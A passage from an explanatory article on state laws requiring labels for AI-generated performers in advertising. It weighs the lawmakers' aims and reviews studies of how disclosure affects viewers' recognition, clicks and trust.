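New York's broadcasters criticized the state's measure as a "labor bill". The Associated Press treated job protection as an ordinary purpose of such laws. Its June story, which ABC News carried, described New York's law as one of many state measures aimed at "boosting job security for real humans" or curbing AI's privacy and safety risks.

The 4As, the ad agencies' association, complained in the same story that legal uncertainty would undermine "creative and technological innovation". On that view, labels could also put companies off AI performers because the rules are a nuisance.

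Manatt used public opinion to predict how companies might respond to the labels. The firm cited surveys in which people were uncomfortable with AI-generated ads, and the 2024 backlash against a Toys "R" Us commercial that used AI to depict the company's founder at different ages. If customers dislike AI-generated people and the law makes advertisers disclose them, some companies may stop using them, whatever legislators intended.

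### What the laws' supporters said

The headline of the announcement of SB 1050 from Governor Newsom's office mentions protecting workers before it mentions disclosure. A post quoted by MediaPost likewise called the bill a response to the risks of AI, "including by protecting workers". In the governor's press release, Senator Ashby said the law protects consumers from false advertising while "disallowing AI to replace real people".

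Ashby's remark misdescribes the law, which still lets a company replace every actor in its ads as long as it labels the prominent synthetic performers. The June version of the bill disclaimed any intention to "restrict or prohibit" the creation of synthetic content. But the remark is good evidence of what Ashby hoped for. In her written statement to the legislature's committees, she began with the hundreds of thousands of people who work in California's creative economy, and said that the lack of transparency threatens that workforce as well as deceiving consumers.

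The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis by describing digital performers that "can compete for roles" with humans. It also described SAG-AFTRA's latest contract with the studios, which adopts a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and bars synthetic performers unless they add significant value to a production. Producers must notify the union and bargain before using one. Because the union limits synthetic performers wherever it can bargain, it presumably expected a label to reduce demand for them. The other supporters in the committee's summary were a labor federation and two technology policy groups. None was a general consumer organization.

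There is also good evidence that the labels are meant to inform consumers. The Senate Judiciary Committee set out the original bill's findings, which concern preventing misleading ads and consumers' interest in knowing about synthetic performers. They don't mention actors. Newsom said the public should be told when the seller in an ad "isn't a person at all". The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, also talked mainly about transparency for consumers.

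There are reasons to discount both sets of statements somewhat. The drafters included a finding that the label is consistent with constitutional protections for commercial speech, so they evidently had a future lawsuit in mind, and a consumer purpose is easier to defend in court. Newsom and Ashby signed and celebrated the law at the union's headquarters, where any politician would stress jobs.

The supporters most likely wanted both to inform consumers and to discourage the use of AI performers. Governor Hochul mentioned both consumers and workers when she said that New York's rule "protects consumers, respects our creative workforce" and promotes responsible innovation. The sponsors announced the second purpose, so "subtext" is not quite the right word for it.

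Pennsylvania's law is a useful comparison because its origins have little to do with performers. Senator Pisciottano told WHYY that AI content had become hard to distinguish from real photos and videos, which made it easier for people to get "scammed or ripped off". The law doesn't require a label merely because an ad's whole cast is AI-generated, so an actors' union would have had little reason to ask for it.

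### How often people recognize AI without a label

A label has little to teach viewers who can already see that an ad is AI-generated. Many of them can't.

In *AI in disguise* (2025), Exner, Hartmann and colleagues studied ads that ran on the advertising platform Taboola in the summer of 2023. They asked five online workers to judge each of 1,751 images from those ads. The workers rated 59 percent of the AI-generated images as human-made or "not sure", and mistook a quarter of the human-made images for AI. The AI images came from Stable Diffusion 2, a crude system by current standards, so AI images have probably become harder to recognize since then.

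Faces also misled the raters, who tended to think that images with faces were human-made, even though Taboola's AI tool was, if anything, more likely than human designers to produce large faces. An advertiser who uses a large AI-generated face may therefore be choosing the kind of AI image that viewers are least likely to suspect.

The study also compared how often people clicked on the ads. The researchers looked for cases where one advertiser had started ads with AI-generated and human-made images on the same day, in the same campaign and for the same product. They found 1,186 such sets, containing 4,633 ads. On average, the AI images did about as well as the human-made ones. The averages looked quite different once the researchers took the workers' ratings into account:

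| Image | Clicks per 100 views if it did not look like AI | Clicks per 100 views if it looked like AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Human-made | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The researchers' estimate, which adjusts for captions, ad prices and many visual features, implies that an image that seemed definitely AI-generated had about 29 percent lower odds of a click than one that seemed definitely human-made.

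This supports the discouragement argument, but only indirectly. Taboola put no AI labels on the ads, and an image that looks artificial may be worse in some way that the researchers did not measure. A label on a lifelike face would reveal that it was made with AI without making the image worse. The researchers also found no significant difference in purchases after the click, although they had less data on those.

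### An experiment in which labels did no harm

MediaScience, an advertising research company, tested labels on video ads with 900 people in the United States. Some saw no label, and the others saw an icon or one of three text labels. Marketing Dive published the main results:

| Label | Knew AI had generated the ad | Liked the ad | Felt positive about the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 63% | 51% |
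| Text in the first three seconds | 46% | 70% | 51% |
| Text in seconds four to six | 40% | 70% | 49% |
| Text throughout | 49% | 69% | 49% |
| Icon throughout | 38% | 56% | 44% |

Almost two-thirds of the people who saw no label did not realize that AI had generated the ad. Even when a text label stayed on the screen the whole time, half the viewers still did not realize this. The kind of label that New York and California require may inform only a minority of the viewers who would not have known without it.

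According to TV Technology's *Study*, none of the labels made a significant difference to how people judged the ad or the brand. MediaScience's chief executive, Duane Varan, concluded that advertisers need not fear the label if the ad is good. He may be right, but if MediaScience divided its participants evenly, each group had about 180 people, and a real drop of five points in liking could easily have gone undetected.

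There is a further problem. Continuous text raised awareness by only 13 percentage points. Suppose that learning about the AI made those 13 people in every hundred much less likely to enjoy the ad, by 30 points each. The score for the whole group would fall by only about four points, which would be lost in the noise. The labels may have done no harm mostly because so few people took them in. (MediaScience also has a commercial interest here, since it developed an AI video platform.)

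The icon had the lowest scores for liking and for attitude to the brand, but those scores are probably due to chance because it barely increased awareness of AI. The clearest practical lesson is that text works better than a symbol and should appear at the start. Viewers preferred the icon, so people don't always choose the label that informs them.

### An experiment in which labels cost clicks

Hyesoo Lee and Anindya Ghose of New York University and two colleagues at Emory University got a very different result when they ran beauty ads on Google's display network, which places banners on websites and apps. Ads that AI had created from scratch drew up to 19 percent more clicks than ads by human experts. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that disclosure reduced clicks by 31.5 percent.

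That figure is easy to misread. As The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* explains, it compares labeled AI ads with unlabeled ads by humans, not with the same AI ads before anyone labeled them. Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a post by a company that sells AI advertising software, gives the underlying numbers from 105,999 ad views and 4,026 clicks:

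| Ad | Clicks per 100 views |
|---|---|
| Created by AI, no label | 4.44 |
| Made by human experts | 3.73 |
| AI involvement disclosed | 2.56 |

The fall in clicks is about 42 percent compared with an unlabeled ad created by AI, though that comparison is rough because the last figure seems to combine ads that AI created with ads that AI only edited. In either case, the label reverses the ranking by clicks. An unlabeled AI ad gets more clicks than a human-made ad and costs less, but an advertiser who has to label it must decide whether the savings are worth the lost clicks.

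Suppose each click is worth 50 cents to a cosmetics company. Over a million views, the labeled AI ad would bring in 11,700 fewer clicks than the human-made one, a loss of $5,850. If photographing a real model costs $10,000 more than generating one, the company would still do better with AI. Over 100 million views, the loss would be $585,000, and the company would do better to hire the model. If these results hold generally, labels would mostly discourage large advertisers from using AI performers. Small advertisers would keep using them, including many who would never have hired an actor.

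It is too early to generalize from the test, which covered one type of product and one ad network. Advertising platforms also choose who sees which ad, so the audiences may have differed, a problem Exner and colleagues discuss for their own data. And the labels described how the image was made, in phrases such as "AI-generated", rather than disclosing that a person in the ad wasn't real. That makes them closer to the sentence Pennsylvania requires than to the labels in New York and California. The best evidence that labels discourage AI therefore applies most directly to Pennsylvania, whose legislators were the least concerned with performers.

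The two experiments do not necessarily conflict, because one measured clicks on a banner and the other measured how much viewers said they liked a video. Many MediaScience viewers also never noticed that AI was involved. A label could make an ad much less effective among people who notice it but have almost no effect across a whole audience that mostly doesn't.

### Information or stigma

Both sides can cite the fall in clicks. Defenders of the labels can say that viewers acted on a fact they cared about, and critics can say that the label scared viewers away from a good product.

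*AI Policy Labeling* (2023), a paper from MIT, distinguishes labels that tell viewers how content was made from labels that reduce the chance of deception. The New York and California labels tell viewers how an ad was made, but they reduce the chance of deception only if viewers would otherwise draw a false conclusion that matters to them.

Labels might inform consumers who see an ad for a raincoat. A photograph of a real model wearing the coat is weak but useful evidence, because it shows that the coat exists and how it hung on someone who wore it. A picture of a generated model provides no such evidence, even if it is accurate. A generated model also can't refuse a script or damage its reputation by promoting a bad product. Shoppers who prefer companies that hire people also need a label to act on that preference. An advertiser who loses those customers by disclosing a true fact has no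 strong complaint.

Critics argue that the label discloses the wrong thing. A shopper who reads "synthetic performer" in a coat advertisement may suspect that the coat is fake too, even if it is excellent and the picture is accurate. No law makes the company disclose flattering lights or pins behind the model's back. The label also puts companies that obey the law at a disadvantage. Viewers often can't recognize AI, so a competitor that omits the label may keep its customers' trust until a prosecutor notices.

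Research outside advertising suggests that the critics' worry is realistic. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), labels made people judge content as less accurate but had little wider effect. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), some of the "AI-generated" labels on faces were false. The labels affected how people's brains processed a face before they had fully evaluated it, but did not change a later brain response associated with emotion. The researchers considered their results a point in favor of labeling.

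To find out whether an ad label informs or stigmatizes, researchers would need to measure what viewers believe about the product. They could show everyone the same accurate picture of a raincoat, label it for half of them, and ask how well the coat fits and how waterproof it is. If the labeled group rated the coat lower, the label would have misled them about the coat, even though it correctly disclosed that the model was AI-generated. Neither the MediaScience results nor the click rates can settle this.

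A label still seems more justified than not when a synthetic performer presents or wears the product. Viewers mistake the performer for a real person, many can't correct the mistake unaided, and a short caption easily does so. When a generated face appears only in the back row of a crowd, the risk that a label will make viewers distrust the whole ad probably outweighs that benefit.

### Labels with more explanation

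Advertisers could reduce the stigma by saying more than the law requires. Kunz, Le and colleagues argue that a company can earn credibility by disclosing *how* it used AI, but not by merely disclosing that it did. Stronach drew a similar lesson in *AI disclosure* from two studies published in June 2026, and recommended telling customers about the human effort that went into an ad.

None of the three labeling laws requires such an explanation. Pennsylvania's sentence is the least informative because "modified or generated" leaves readers to guess which. But if it is true, a retailer could add "The coat is real and we photographed it in our studio" beside the required words. This would address shoppers' most likely worry, but it would take up more of the screen, and a radio advertiser would hardly have time for it.

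In *AI Transparency Won't Build Trust Unless It Solves the Right Problem*, written for the advertising industry, Adams argues that disclosure is meaningful when AI changes who an ad represents or whether it is authentic. A notice that says only "AI was used" may not address the real problem. By that reasoning, California's reference to a synthetic performer is better than a generic AI label. It is also better for the union, because it draws attention to the absence of a human actor.

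### What people say they want

In an April 2026 Meltwater and YouGov survey of nearly 10,000 people in seven markets, 86 percent said AI-generated content should be disclosed, according to the Daily Tribune's *Transparency always wins* (2026). Such broad support helps explain the lopsided votes for these laws. But the question covered all AI-generated content, not just advertisements, and respondents didn't have to give anything up to say yes.

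MediaScience asked about particular uses of AI in ads and got lower, more varied figures. They match the state laws fairly well in some places and poorly in others:

| Use of AI | Share who want a label | State rules |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated humans | 60% | Label in New York; label in California if prominent |
| Animals | 46% | No label for a synthetic performer |
| Product placement | 45% | Label in Pennsylvania if it gives a false impression of the product |
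| Voices | 45% | Label in California; New York exempts audio ads |
| Backgrounds | 35% | No label for a synthetic performer |
| Translation or dubbing | 23% | Exempt in New York and California |
| Color and lighting | 21% | Usually no label |

The public most wants labels on AI-generated people, which supports New York's and California's decision to require disclosure for them. The exemption for translation also looks sensible. The survey gives less support to California's decision to cover voices, since fewer than half of respondents wanted those labeled. However, the hearing on podcasts suggests that listeners may not know how good synthetic voices have become.

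The most favorable figures for disclosure come from an older poll by Publicis Media and Yahoo, which showed 1,200 US consumers ads with AI disclosures. A quarter of them noticed the disclosures. Adweek's *People want to know when AI is used in ads, research confirms* linked noticing to a 73 percent rise in the ads' trustworthiness and a 96 percent rise in trust in the brand. If those figures compare people who noticed the label with people who didn't, they are weak evidence that disclosure raises trust, because people who read an ad's small print may already have liked the brand more. Both companies also earn money from advertising and would benefit if labels proved harmless.

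### Advertisers and actors since June 2026

No published study appears to show whether advertisers have used fewer AI-generated people since New York's law took effect. Law firms' accounts differ. Manatt expects some companies to switch to AI copies of real models, while ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* describes advertisers as increasingly replacing or supplementing human actors with synthetic performers. Neither firm gives figures.

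The available figures are old or indirect. By mid-August 2023, about a month after Taboola opened its AI tool to all English-language advertisers, 6 percent of the advertisers in the study by Exner and colleagues had used it at least once. Virtual influencers can earn a great deal without hiding that they are artificial. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted estimates of about $73,920 per post for Lil' Miquela and $34,320 for Lu, the AI-generated face of the Brazilian retailer Magalu. The success of famous characters with millions of followers is weak evidence of how customers would respond to an anonymous AI-generated model, but it suggests that they don't reject every AI-generated person they know about.

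There seems to be no reliable count of how much commercial work human actors have lost to AI, either. Tim Friedlander's testimony about AI voices on more than 100 radio stations concerned one network. Records of the payments that union producers owe SAG-AFTRA's benefit plans for some uses of synthetic performers could provide part of the count, but they would miss nonunion ads, where most of the replacement may happen.

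Even good figures on jobs would be hard to interpret. AI video keeps getting cheaper and more realistic, so the use of synthetic performers could rise in New York even if the label slowed the increase. Comparing New York with other states would help, but many national advertisers may run the same labeled ad everywhere.

The effect of a label would be easier to isolate in local radio. From January, an ad with an invented AI voice will need a spoken label in Los Angeles but not in New York City. Researchers could record a sample of local ads in both cities before January and again the following summer. If AI voices became rarer in Los Angeles but not in New York, the label would be the most likely reason. Researchers would still have to find out whether advertisers feared listeners' reaction or just didn't want to lose three seconds of the ad to the label.
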